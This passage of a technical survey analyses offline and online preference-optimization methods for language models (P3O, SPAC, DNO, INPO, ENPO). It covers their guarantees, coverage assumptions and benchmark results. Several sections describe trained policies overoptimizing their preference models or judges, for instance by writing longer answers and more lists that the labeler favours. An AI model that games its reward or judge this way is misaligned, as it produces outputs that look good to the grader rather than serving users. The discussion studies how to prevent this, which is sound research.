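(average reward of π) − (average reward of π_opp).

This matches objectives that Fisch et al. and Liu et al. each proposed in 2024. However, those methods often fix the opponent, and both compute the worst reward function with a formula instead of training it. Subtracting the opponent's reward is necessary because adding the same constant to every reward leaves all Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. Without the subtraction, training could lower every reward without limit and with no penalty in D.

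### Where the algorithm departs from the theory

Lemma 3.2 guarantees that the exact restricted policy nearly ties every covered rival, and its proof relies on a payoff that never overestimates the policy. P3O instead maximizes an upper bound on the payoff, so a high score may only mean that the chosen opponent is weak. For the policy that always plays A, with a uniform π_mix and η = 10, the exact soft minimum is 0.48. The bound is 0.51 if the chosen opponent always plays C, but 1.01 if it always plays B, which is higher than any possible win rate. The pessimistic argument would still hold if P3O maximized a lower bound. The lemma therefore motivates P3O but doesn't apply to the policy P3O returns.

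The language-model experiments also set α = 0, which removes the explicit restriction to the data. Gupta and colleagues explain that α has no influence on P3O because π_ref and π_b are similar in these experiments. This holds for the original objective, because mixing π_ref with an identical π_b changes nothing. But the algorithm mixes π_b with π̄, which moves away from π_ref during training. If π̄ produced a response 1,000 times as often as π_b does, the opponent with α = 0.1 would produce it about 500 times as often as π_b, before normalization. With α = 0, only the KL penalty on the policies averaged in π̄ pulls the opponent back toward the data.

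It is also unclear how similar the two policies are. In the helpfulness experiment, the reference policy is a Google model, while the comparisons come from a dataset that Anthropic collected with its own models. Two instruction-tuned models can be very far apart in KL divergence, as Ye and colleagues found with two Gemma models.

Only the small tabular test directly compares α = 0.1 with α = 0. Each run used 500 sampled comparisons and a grid search instead of the training loop. The version space allowed each win rate to differ from its estimate by some number of standard deviations, and Gupta and colleagues chose the smallest number that kept the true preference function inside. A real learner couldn't choose the number this way, because doing so requires knowing the true preferences.

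### Two language-model experiments

Both experiments train a policy against a model fitted to human comparisons. In the summarization task, TL;DR, the policy writes short summaries of Reddit posts. The policy is a T5 model with 770 million parameters, which Gupta and colleagues first trained on human-written summaries. The preference and reward models are T5 models with 3 billion parameters. Making the preference model larger than the policy is a common way to reduce overoptimization, so all the methods had this protection.

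The second task uses Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which an assistant writes the next turn of a conversation. Here the policy, reward model and preference model are all PaLM-based models with 8 billion parameters each.

The experiments compare P3O with three methods that don't use pessimism. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient algorithm that raises the probability of responses with a high reward, and DPO trains directly on the preference data. Nash-EMA, which Munos and colleagues introduced, trains the policy against a moving average of its past versions under a fixed preference model. P3O with α = 0 would behave much like Nash-EMA if λ were large enough to keep the preference model fixed, so comparing P3O with Nash-EMA is the closest the paper comes to testing pessimism alone.

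Gemini 1.5 Flash judged every comparison. The main measure was how often it preferred a trained policy's response to the reference policy's. Gupta and colleagues tuned each method's settings to maximize this measure, and they used each method's best checkpoint when comparing methods directly. This is fairer to methods that peak early and then decline, but it also means that the same judge was used to select the models and to score them.

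On summarization, P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates than the other methods, and further training did not make them worse. REINFORCE and Nash-EMA leveled off at lower win rates. DPO's win rate fell substantially with prolonged training, even though its settings had been tuned to avoid this. In head-to-head comparisons, P3O and PRPO beat all three baselines.

In the training curves, each method's objective improved steadily even when the judged quality of its responses rose and then fell, so a developer can't detect the problem from the objective.

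P3O also did better than PRPO, and Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence for general preference models. Like the earlier comparisons of model accuracy, the result is only weak evidence that the data contain cycles, and it doesn't show that finding an equilibrium helped.

### Longer answers and more lists

Length accounts for part of the difference between the methods. On summarization, DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA learned to write summaries significantly longer than those in the dataset. P3O and PRPO settled at an average length close to that of the summaries people had preferred.

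On helpfulness, every method produced longer answers than those in the data, but the answers from REINFORCE and Nash-EMA ended up 40–50% longer than those from P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE formatted nearly all its answers as lists, and Nash-EMA more than half. Lists were much less common in the preference data, and P3O and PRPO stayed closer to that frequency.

The helpfulness win rates are less favorable to pessimism. Nash-EMA did about as well as P3O and PRPO against the reference policy, and it was the only baseline they did not beat head to head. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the judge and the model used in training both favoring long answers with many lists. When they asked the judge to look for helpful and concise answers, the win rates of P3O and PRPO against Nash-EMA rose sharply.

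If people find the long answers tiresome, Nash-EMA exploited a flaw in the preference model that P3O avoided. But if people asking for help want more detail, Nash-EMA gave them what they wanted, and the second test penalized it for doing so, because a request for concision favors the method with shorter answers. Human ratings could show which is the case, but an automated judge can't, because its verdict changes with its instructions. The summarization result is easier to interpret, because there P3O and PRPO won under the ordinary instructions while writing shorter summaries.

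### Length and KL divergence

On the summarization task, REINFORCE exploited length even though its policy stayed closer to the reference policy, in KL divergence, than those of P3O and PRPO. A KL limit strict enough to prevent this would therefore also have ruled out the policies that did better.

A model's summaries can become much longer with only a small increase in KL divergence. Suppose a model stops after each sentence with probability 1/2, so its summaries average two sentences. Lowering the probability to 1/3 raises the average to three, a 50% increase, but the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.17, about a quarter of what choosing the best of four samples can produce. A KL penalty depends on how much the probabilities change, regardless of whether the preference model's judgment of the change is reliable.

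P3O can respond to that difference. When the policy starts writing longer summaries than its moving average, the preference model can lower their estimated win rate, and the penalty D limits this only to the extent that comparisons in the data show longer summaries are better. This would explain why P3O's summaries stopped growing near the length that people had preferred, although the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism.

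*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a similar pattern for scalar rewards. It trained policies with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, on an ordinary reward model and on a pessimistic one, with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, PPO exploited the ordinary reward model. With the pessimistic model, PPO found high-quality policies far from the reference policy without needing the penalty. This supports the idea that pessimism can partly replace the KL penalty, but the paper doesn't test P3O or any other method based on a preference game.

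### How far the results reach

The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. T5 dates from around 2020, the cited PaLM report from 2023, and the Gemini 1.5 judge from 2024. Newer preference models may make fewer mistakes about length and format, which would leave less for pessimism to correct. But stronger policies may exploit mistakes in ways that are harder to recognize than a long list. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

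These results also give little evidence about whether the policy is near an equilibrium. Beating the reference policy and four other trained models doesn't show that a policy would do well against its strongest opponent, which may behave differently from all of them. A policy can have a high win rate against the reference policy and still have a large duality gap, as the policy that always plays A does in the running example.

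No independent replication of the language-model runs seems to have appeared, and the closest later work uses different methods. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the dataset and combine them with a worst-case rule that favors responses on which the policies agree. Their method, PEPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor knowledge of π_b, whereas P3O uses samples from π_b, or from π_ref in its place, to keep the preference model close to P̂.

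For problems small enough to list every response, Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires only single-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues' impossibility theorem rules out such a guarantee for the von Neumann winner under general preferences, so PEPO can't fill the gap between P3O and the restricted objective. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) is a more recent paper on equilibrium policies when preferences are uncertain.

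## SPAC and other self-play methods that scale

P3O trains a preference model against the policy, so a developer must train two large models at once. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (SPAC; Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) combines the two into a single network. SPAC's convergence theorem requires only single-policy coverage, but it assumes a Bradley–Terry reward. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) scale just as well without assuming a Bradley–Terry reward, but neither has explicit pessimism.

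### A critic that has to fit the data

SPAC alternates between a policy and a critic f, which gives each response a score. In round t, the critic is the function that minimizes

L(f, π_t) + ω E(f).

Here L(f, π_t) is the average score of the current policy's responses minus the average score of responses in the dataset. E(f) measures how badly f fits the recorded comparisons when it serves as a Bradley–Terry reward (it is the average negative log-likelihood). The critic therefore rates the policy as low as the data allow, and the weight ω sets how much the fit counts. The policy then shifts toward responses with high scores,

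π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(λ f_t(y)),

where λ is a step size. Despite the name, no policy plays against another policy. The two players are the policy and its critic.

We can calculate the critic's correction exactly when there are only two responses, R and G. Suppose a large dataset comes from a reference policy that writes R with probability ρ and G otherwise. If the current policy always writes R, the critic lowers R's estimated chance of beating G by 1/(2ωρ). At ω = 10, the correction is 0.1 when ρ is 1/2. When ρ is 1/100, it would be 5, which is larger than any probability, so R's score falls to the lowest value the function class allows. The correction shrinks with more data only if ω grows, and the theorem sets ω proportional to √n.

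This kind of pessimism is weaker than a lower bound for every response, but it is enough. The true reward r is one of the candidate critics, so the chosen critic must do at least as well on the combined objective:

L(f_t, π_t) ≤ L(r, π_t) + ω[E(r) − E(f_t)].

The bracket is at most of order 1/n, because a wrong reward rarely fits the labels much better than the true one. The critic may overestimate individual responses, but it rarely overestimates the policy's average advantage over the dataset's responses. Ji and colleagues call this on-average pessimism. It avoids the need to compute a confidence interval for each response, which is intractable for a neural network.

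### One loss instead of two models

The two steps collapse into one because each policy update reveals the critic behind it. Rearranging the update gives

f_t(y) = λ⁻¹ log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] + a constant for each prompt.

Both L and E use only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. SPAC can then search for the next policy directly, by minimizing

average of λ⁻¹{log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − log[π(y′)/π_t(y′)]} − ω · average of log σ(λ⁻¹{log[π(y⁺)/π_t(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_t(y⁻)]}).

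In the first average, y is a new response from π_t and y′ is a response from the dataset. Minimizing this average makes the policy's latest responses less likely relative to the recorded ones. The second average is the DPO loss on the recorded comparisons, where y⁺ beat y⁻. It keeps the probability of the policy's responses up when the comparisons support them, but if the comparisons contain nothing relevant, the first term lowers that probability. One round of SPAC reduces to DPO when ω is very large and to SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) when ω = 0. SPIN treats the dataset's responses as always better than the model's own.

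### What the theorem requires

The output is a random choice among the T policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average reward falls short of the best policy π° by at most a constant times

(Cκ + R) √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R √(KL(π° ‖ π₁)/T).

Rewards lie between −R and R, Π is the policy class, and π₁ is the starting policy. The coverage coefficient C involves only two policies, π° and the reference policy. It compares a reward function's error when one response comes from each with its error when both come from the reference policy.

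The constant κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid, so it grows exponentially with R, as in the reward interface of Wang, Liu and Jin. It is about 9.5 at R = 1 and about 22,000 at R = 5. These figures take the slope over reward differences up to 2R, because two rewards can differ by that much, though the paper only goes up to R. The last term can also take many rounds to shrink. If R = 1, the KL divergence is 10 and the constant in that term is 1, reducing the term to 0.1 takes 1,000 rounds. The recommended ω depends on C, which a developer can't measure.

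SPAC's guarantee doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Huang and colleagues, because the Bradley–Terry assumption excludes their games, in which three responses that tie with one another perform differently against a fourth. SPAC's proof also relies on this assumption when it compares two policies through their advantages over the dataset's responses. Subtracting one advantage from the other gives the difference in quality if rewards are scalar, but with general preferences, two policies can do equally well against the dataset's responses even though one always beats the other.

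When preferences are cyclic, SPAC would therefore apply pessimism to the wrong quantity. With plenty of uniform data in the running example, it would end up always playing A, like any other reward maximizer.

### SPAC on a 7-billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B and used the 60,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labeled. They split the comparisons into three parts and ran one round on each. The scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests that includes TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8k (school mathematics).

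| Model | Average of six tests | TruthfulQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.10 | 43.03 | 39.65 |
| DPO | 61.95 | 49.52 | 36.01 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 62.68 | 57.66 | 38.97 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 60.57 | 53.97 | 34.87 |
| SPAC, round 1 | 63.05 | 54.43 | 38.67 |
| SPAC, round 3 | 64.47 | 55.78 | 40.86 |

SPAC kept improving on average while SPIN declined after its first round, and SPAC was the only one of the three methods to end with a higher mathematics score than the starting model. Nearly half of SPAC's total gain comes from TruthfulQA. Pessimism may explain why SPAC performed better, as Ji and colleagues conjecture, but SPAC also updates its reference policy every round, unlike their DPO baseline. A comparison with DPO run for three rounds would have separated the two explanations. The tests measure knowledge and reasoning, not whether anyone prefers the answers, so they don't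 directly measure overoptimization. Every result comes from a single random seed.

The experiments also used a loss that the theorem doesn't cover. Large values of ω made optimization unstable, so Ji and colleagues set ω = 1. With the original loss, that value would outweigh the data. In the two-response example, it lowers R's estimated win rate by 1 even when the reference policy writes R half the time. They therefore passed the first term through a log-sigmoid, which keeps it from becoming arbitrarily negative.

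### Direct Nash Optimization

DNO keeps the general preference model and has nothing like SPAC's critic. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, start from the reward used in SPO, r_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t), and train the next policy to reproduce differences in that reward. For two responses, the target and the prediction are

z = σ(r_t(y) − r_t(y′)),
ẑ = σ(λ⁻¹{log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − log[π(y′)/π_t(y′)]}),

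and the loss is −z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ). REBEL fits the same relation by least squares.

If every update is exact, the no-regret argument applies and the average policy approaches the von Neumann winner. For inexact updates, Rosset and colleagues bound the squared distance between the learned policy and the exact update by order C_t/N, ignoring other factors. Here N is the number of training pairs, and C_t measures how well those pairs cover the learned policy and its target. A learner that samples from π_t can keep C_t fairly small by taking small steps, so DNO needs coverage of its next step rather than of every opponent. But the bound takes the rewards r_t as given, so it doesn't account for errors in the preference function.

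They also prove that each exact update beats the policy before it:

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + λ⁻¹ KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

When preferences form a cycle, a learner can beat its predecessor at every step and still return to where it started. For example, it could move from always choosing B to always choosing A, then to always choosing C, and back to always choosing B.

The exact win rates aren't available for a language model, so the practical version of DNO approximates them. In each round, it samples five responses per prompt from the current policy, adds one from GPT-4-Turbo, and has GPT-4-Turbo score all six on a six-point scale. It then pairs responses whose scores are far apart and trains on the pairs with the DPO loss, using π_t as the reference. This loss treats the better response as a certain winner, whereas the exact target z can't exceed σ(1), about 0.73, because win rates lie between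 0 and 1. Rosset and colleagues justify the change by rescaling the rewards and keeping only pairs with a large margin.

The scoring step also loses some of the generality that motivates the method. Each of the six responses to a prompt gets one score, so the pairs built from them are always transitive. Preference cycles could arise only if a response's score depended on which other responses appeared beside it.

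DNO's headline result, from April 2024, is a 33% win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. The 7-billion-parameter Orca-2.5 model reached that rate after six rounds of training and about 600,000 prompts. The paper reports a rise from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is unadjusted; the adjusted starting rate was 10.8%. In a smaller comparison using only UltraFeedback prompts, DNO reached 22.6% and offline DPO 19.5%.

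Tsai, Nanda and colleagues independently reimplemented practical DNO in 2024 and reported the results in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). Three rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B, so the gains aren't limited to one base model. But GPT-4o supplied the sixth response, scored the candidates and judged the final test, so some of the improvement may be a growing resemblance to GPT-4o. When Tsai and colleagues left out GPT-4o's responses in a separate set of runs, the win rate dropped by 6.9 points. They trained each configuration only once and did not test for cyclic preferences.

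### Iterative Nash Policy Optimization

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating win rates at all. INPO aims at the regularized Nash policy, so each update stays close to the reference policy as well as to the current one. Define

h(y, y′) = log[π(y)/π(y′)] − (λ/η) log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] − (1 − λ/η) log[π_t(y)/π_t(y′)].

For the exact update, h(y, y′) equals λ[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)]. INPO instead samples two responses from π_t, obtains one label, and minimizes the average of

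(h(winner, loser) − λ/2)².

A constant target can replace the win rates because h splits into a term for y minus the same term for y′. If y′ is a random response from π_t, a single vote between y and y′ is an unbiased estimate of y's win rate against π_t. Averaging over many pairs therefore recovers the right update, provided that both responses are independent samples from π_t.

The experiments draw eight responses per prompt, run a tournament, and train on the winner and the loser. These pairs give a clearer signal, but they aren't independent draws from the policy, so the equivalence no longer holds exactly.

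Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that the last policy converges, not just the average, when win rates are exact and probability ratios are bounded. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, the KL divergence from the regularized Nash policy to the policy at round T is at most 32c²η²/(T + 1), where c is at least 1. At η = 10 and c = 1, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 32,000 rounds, while the experiments ran for only three. The paper leaves the effect of finite data to future work.

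Its main experiments, published at ICLR 2025, start from a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B model. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions. Both columns give percentage win rates against GPT-4 models, and the AlpacaEval 2 rates are adjusted for response length.

| Method | Source of the labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
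| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

Switching INPO's labels from a Bradley–Terry reward model to a preference model added 5.0 points on AlpacaEval 2. Switching from iterative DPO to INPO added 9.3 points even with the reward model, whose labels can't contain a cycle. Most of INPO's advantage in this comparison must therefore come from something other than handling intransitive preferences, such as a more stable update.

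### Fresh responses and fresh labels

DNO and INPO count as online methods because they generate new responses in every round. Whether they learn anything new about people's preferences depends on who labels those responses.

In the dataset with only three comparisons of A and C, the fitted model P̂ gives A a 67% chance of beating C, but the true chance is 40%. If a learner generated a million new pairs and labeled them with P̂, A would win about 67% of its matches with C, and a preference model refitted to these labels would repeat the error with more confidence. The new labels depend only on P̂ and chance, so they add no information about people's preferences. Adding a hundred new human comparisons of A and C to the original three would help far more, leaving only about a 3% chance that A would still be ahead.

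New responses do help the learner solve P̂'s game, but only better labels can reduce P̂'s own error.

Rosset and colleagues ran DNO for three rounds, pooled all the labeled pairs, and retrained the original model on them in a single pass. The labels were the same, but the responses no longer came from the model's current policy. The retrained model had a win rate of 18.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.6% for the model trained in rounds, which suggests that fresh responses help even without additional labels. However, the retrained model did better on MT-Bench, a test with 80 two-part questions (7.70 against 7.48 out of 10), so the evidence is mixed.

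Whether labels count as fresh also depends on whose preferences the developer wants to satisfy. DNO queries GPT-4-Turbo in every round, so its labels are fully fresh if GPT-4-Turbo's preferences are the true preference function. If the developer wants to satisfy human preferences instead, GPT-4-Turbo is a fixed approximation, and its consistent mistakes will persist through every round. INPO's theory assumes access to the true preference function, but its experiments used fixed evaluation models trained on earlier data.

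A consistent labeling mistake can also compound, because each round trains on responses from the last. Rosset and colleagues warn that annotation errors propagate this way, and that the only remedy is to go back to the round that introduced them. In their largest run, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 14.6% after the second round to 33.1% after the sixth, while the MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 6.97, close to where it started. In Tsai and colleagues' Mistral run, the average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. Both patterns are what one would expect from a policy that exploits its labeler's biases, but neither proves it, because MT-Bench is small and longer answers can be better.

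SPAC also generates new responses, but without collecting labels for them. It samples them from the current policy so that the critic can give lower scores to responses that the recorded comparisons don't support. Among the methods for general preferences, P3O has a comparable step, but DNO and INPO don't.

### Exploring beyond the current policy

INPO can fail under a weak KL penalty because new human labels can't correct an error about a response that never comes up. To address this, Nan and colleagues proposed Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) in June 2026, which adds a second policy used only to supply informative responses. This explorer looks for responses on which the current policy disagrees with some alternative policy that roughly agrees with it on all the pairs collected so far. It resembles the enhancer of Ye and colleagues, but it searches over policies, so it doesn't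 need a separate preference model or an exact solver for the game.

ENPO also rewards the new policy for giving high probability to the previous policy's recent responses. This keeps consecutive policies close together, which stabilizes the updates. Nan and colleagues call this reward term pessimistic, but it has little to do with judging a policy by its worst plausible value.

With these two changes, the bound on ENPO's total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T and does not depend exponentially on η. ENPO still needs an impractical number of labels. By round t, it has collected about t² responses and compares each of them with t new ones, so 100 rounds take about 26 million comparisons. For a second version, BENPO, the sum of the duality gaps is at most proportional to η log T, but this version again needs an exact solver.

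For language models, Nan and colleagues replace the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes less compute, and call the resulting method DENPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts each. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs, with win rates in percent.

| Method | η | Step size | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
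| Starting model | – | – | 28.6 | 36.4 |
| INPO | 400 | 133 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 50.8 ± 1.9 |
| INPO | 1,600 | 1,067 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 17.7 ± 5.4 |
| DENPO | 400 | 133 | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
| DENPO | 1,600 | 1,067 | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

At INPO's usual settings, exploration made no clear difference. With a weaker penalty and larger steps, INPO scored below the starting model, while DENPO reached its best scores. These runs differ greatly from the theory. For η = 400, the ENPO theorem sets a step size of about 0.005, but the runs used 133. At the same η, the lower bound implies that INPO can fail on a specially constructed game until it has collected more than 10⁴¹ samples, yet on ordinary prompts it gained 17 points on AlpacaEval 2.

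All the labels in these experiments came from one fixed reward model, so exploration could find new responses but not correct that model's mistakes. INPO's collapse could be due to unstable training, overoptimization of the reward model, or both. Repeating the runs with a separate set of human ratings after each round would help distinguish these causes.

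## KL-regularized games solved without pessimism

INPO uses a KL penalty to keep its policy near a reference model, and its theory assumes the win rates are known exactly. A fixed dataset gives only estimates, and PELHF guards against their errors by evaluating every policy pessimistically. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang et al., April 2026) proves that the KL penalty can provide enough protection without pessimism. The learner estimates the payoffs, solves the regularized game as if the estimates were correct, and still approaches the regularized Nash policy. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, while PELHF's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

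The algorithm has two steps.

1. Fit a payoff function ĝ by least squares, choosing the member of a class G that comes closest to the recorded outcomes.
2. Compute the equilibrium of the KL-regularized game with ĝ as the payoff.

The theorem covers any two-player zero-sum game in which each player acts once and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. In a preference game the payoff is the win probability, so ĝ is a fitted preference model P̂. If the two win probabilities sum to 1 under every candidate model, both players use the same equilibrium policy, π̂.

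### Why the penalty makes small errors cheap

Suppose there are only two responses, and A beats B with probability 0.51, but the fitted model estimates 0.49. Without KL regularization, the learner always plays B and has a shortfall of 0.01. With KL regularization, a uniform reference policy and η = 10, the Nash policy plays A 52.5% of the time and the learned policy plays it 47.5% of the time, so the shortfall is 0.0005.

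If A's true advantage and the error were both half as large, the shortfall would halve without the penalty but fall to a quarter with it. A fitted model's average squared error shrinks like 1/n, so a loss proportional to the squared error also shrinks like 1/n, while a loss proportional to the error itself shrinks only like 1/√n.

### Moving the error from the learned policy to the equilibrium

Preference games are symmetric, which makes the proof shorter than for the general payoffs that Zhang and colleagues treat. For a single prompt, BR(π̂) denotes the best response to π̂ under the true preferences.

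Their first lemma states that a player who uses π against a fixed opponent, instead of the best response, loses exactly η⁻¹ KL(π ‖ best response). Since π̂ gets a payoff of 1/2 against its own copy, its shortfall is

η⁻¹ KL(π̂ ‖ BR(π̂)).

Both of these policies tilt the reference policy by a softmax, π̂ according to P̂(y ≻ π̂) and BR(π̂) according to P(y ≻ π̂). By the second lemma, if the log-weights of two softmax policies differ by at most s, the KL divergence between them is at most s²/2. The shortfall is therefore at most

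(η/2) · max over y of [P̂(y ≻ π̂) − P(y ≻ π̂)]².

The loss is now proportional to a squared error, as a 1/n rate requires. But the error is measured on matches against the learned policy π̂, and unilateral coverage only guarantees data on matches that involve π⋆, so the rest of the proof replaces π̂ with π⋆ in the error term.

It begins by splitting the shortfall into two losses:

η⁻¹ KL(π⋆ ‖ BR(π̂)) + η⁻¹ KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆).

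The first is what π⋆ loses against π̂ by not being the best response to it, and the second is what π̂ loses against π⋆. The first loss involves no estimation error, because π⋆ and BR(π̂) are best responses to different opponents under the same true preferences. Let d = Σ_y |π̂(y) − π⋆(y)|. Replacing π⋆ with π̂ as the opponent changes any win rate by at most d/2, so the first loss is at most ηd²/8.

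It remains to show that π̂ is close to π⋆. Comparing their log-weights gives

KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆) + KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂) = η[P̂(π̂ ≻ π̂) − P̂(π⋆ ≻ π̂) − P(π̂ ≻ π⋆) + P(π⋆ ≻ π⋆)].

The first and last terms in the bracket are 1/2, and P̂(π⋆ ≻ π̂) is 1 − P̂(π̂ ≻ π⋆). The right side therefore reduces to

η[P̂(π̂ ≻ π⋆) − P(π̂ ≻ π⋆)].

This is the model's error on a single match, with π⋆ on one side. The error on π̂'s match with itself is zero, because any preference model gives that match a value of 1/2. Munos and colleagues' uniqueness proof relies on the same cancellation. For general zero-sum games, Zhang and colleagues get the cancellation from skew symmetry, since whatever one player gains from an error in the payoffs, the other loses.

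Now let e⋆ be the largest value of |P̂(y ≻ π⋆) − P(y ≻ π⋆)| over responses y. The model makes no error when π⋆ plays itself, so its error on π̂ against π⋆ comes only from the difference between the two policies and is at most d·e⋆. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that the two KL divergences add up to at least d². So d² ≤ η·d·e⋆, and therefore

d ≤ η e⋆.

This is the stability lemma. It says that the learned policy must be near the equilibrium if the model is accurate about how each response does against the equilibrium. Errors on any other match can't move it far. The same inequalities limit the second loss to η(e⋆)², so

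shortfall ≤ (η + η³/8)(e⋆)².

Zhang and colleagues get 2η + 10η³ instead of η + η³/8, partly because their payoffs have twice the range and need not be symmetric, and partly because they use looser inequalities.

The last step uses coverage. Averaged over prompts, (e⋆)² is at most C times the model's mean squared error on the data, where C is a unilateral coverage coefficient. With probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gap is then at most a constant times

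(η + η³) · C · log(|G|/δ) / n.

Their C is stricter than the proof requires. It takes the worst pair of candidate functions separately for each prompt and pair of responses, as PELHF's bonus version does, but the proof would also work with one pair of functions for all prompts.

The running example shows how much depends on η. Take the dataset with only three comparisons of A with C, where P̂ gives A a 0.67 chance of beating C instead of 0.4. With a uniform reference policy, the results are:

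| η | Regularized Nash policy (A, B, C) | Learned policy (A, B, C) | Shortfall | Bound with η + η³/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37, 0.31, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.43, 0.15, 0.42 | 0.83, 0.03, 0.14 | 0.063 | 1.8 |

At η = 1, a large error about one matchup barely changes the policy. At η = 10, the learned policy plays A 83% of the time. Without regularization, it would make the mistake of always playing A.

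### When the slower rate gives the better bound

The factor 2η + 10η³ is 12 at η = 1, 10,020 at η = 10 and 1,250,100 at η = 50. PELHF's bound has no such factor when C is fixed, so a 1/n rate doesn't always mean the learner needs less data.

The next table gives the number of comparisons each bound requires for a shortfall of 0.05, with C = 10 and log(|G|/δ) = 20. The third column uses the explicit constants in the paper's proofs. The fourth uses η + η³/8 and a tighter bound on the mean squared regression error, about 5 log(|G|/δ)/n compared with about 44 log(|G|/δ)/n in the paper. The tighter bound is possible because votes and win rates lie between 0 and 1.

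| η | 2η + 10η³ | Paper's constants | Preference-game constants | PELHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.1 million | 22,500 | 2.56 million |
| 10 | 10,020 | 1.7 billion | 2.7 million | 2.56 million |
| 50 | 1,250,100 | 218 billion | 314 million | 2.56 million |
| 400 | 640,000,800 | 110 trillion | 160 billion | 2.56 million |

The comparison slightly favors the newer method because it uses the same C for both, although PELHF's coefficient is never larger than the newer method's. Even so, the newer method's 1/n bound is clearly better only under a strong penalty. PELHF's bound is better whenever the developer can accept a shortfall above a threshold that falls roughly as 1/η³. With the preference-game constants, this threshold is about 0.047 at η = 10 and 0.0004 at η = 50. At η = 1, the newer bound is better for every shortfall that matters.

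Experiments with language models have used values on both sides of this divide. Ye and colleagues trained offline IPO at η between 1 and 10, while Nan and colleagues ran INPO at 400 and 1,600. At the larger values, the fast rate gives no useful guarantee. The algorithm may not do worse there, because the true error can be far below an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues prove no matching lower bound, so the cubic growth may come from the proof rather than the problem.

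### Self-play on the fitted game

Computing an exact equilibrium is impractical for a language model, so Zhang and colleagues also analyze self-play. Both players start at π_ref, and the fitted payoffs stay fixed throughout. In a preference game the two players remain identical, so one policy is enough. Its update in round t is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − α_t/η) · π_ref(y)^(α_t/η) · exp(α_t P̂(y ≻ π_t)), with α_t = 2η/(t + 2).

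The first round moves fully to the best response to the reference policy, and later rounds take progressively smaller steps. Unrolling the updates shows that each policy is a softmax of the average win rate over past rounds, with more weight on recent ones. INPO approximates this update by regression, so running INPO on a fixed preference model is one way to implement it.

The last policy converges to the equilibrium of the fitted game, so there is no need to average over rounds. After T rounds, the KL divergences from the two equilibrium policies to the players' current policies add up to at most 16η²/(T + 1). Unlike INPO's similar bound, the final theorem also accounts for the finite dataset, with a duality gap of order

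η/√(T + 1) + (η + η³) · C · log(|G|/δ)/n.

With the proof's constant of 24 on the first term, reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 58,000 rounds at η = 1 and 5.8 million at η = 10. Actual convergence can be much faster. In the running example with exact win rates and η = 10, the policy starts uniform and after ten rounds has probabilities of about 0.42, 0.17 and 0.41, close to the equilibrium.

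The theorem assumes exact updates, and the paper reports no experiments, so it leaves open how much error approximate updates would add on a language model.

### What pessimism achieves with scalar rewards

For scalar rewards, a fast rate is possible under much weaker coverage, but the known method uses pessimism. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. The paper's pessimistic algorithm needs on the order of η·D²/ε samples for a shortfall of ε, where D² measures coverage of the optimal policy alone.

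The softmax formula explains why pessimism helps. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the learner underestimates the reward of y. The learner's loss is at most η/2 times the average of Δ² under some policy between the learned one and the optimal one. If the estimates are pessimistic, Δ is never negative, and the learned policy gives too little weight to responses where Δ is large. The average of Δ² therefore rises from the learned policy to the optimal one, and the loss is at most η/2 times the average under the optimal policy. So data that cover the optimal policy limit the loss.

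The argument fails if some estimates are too high, because data on the optimal policy say nothing about responses that the learned policy overrates.

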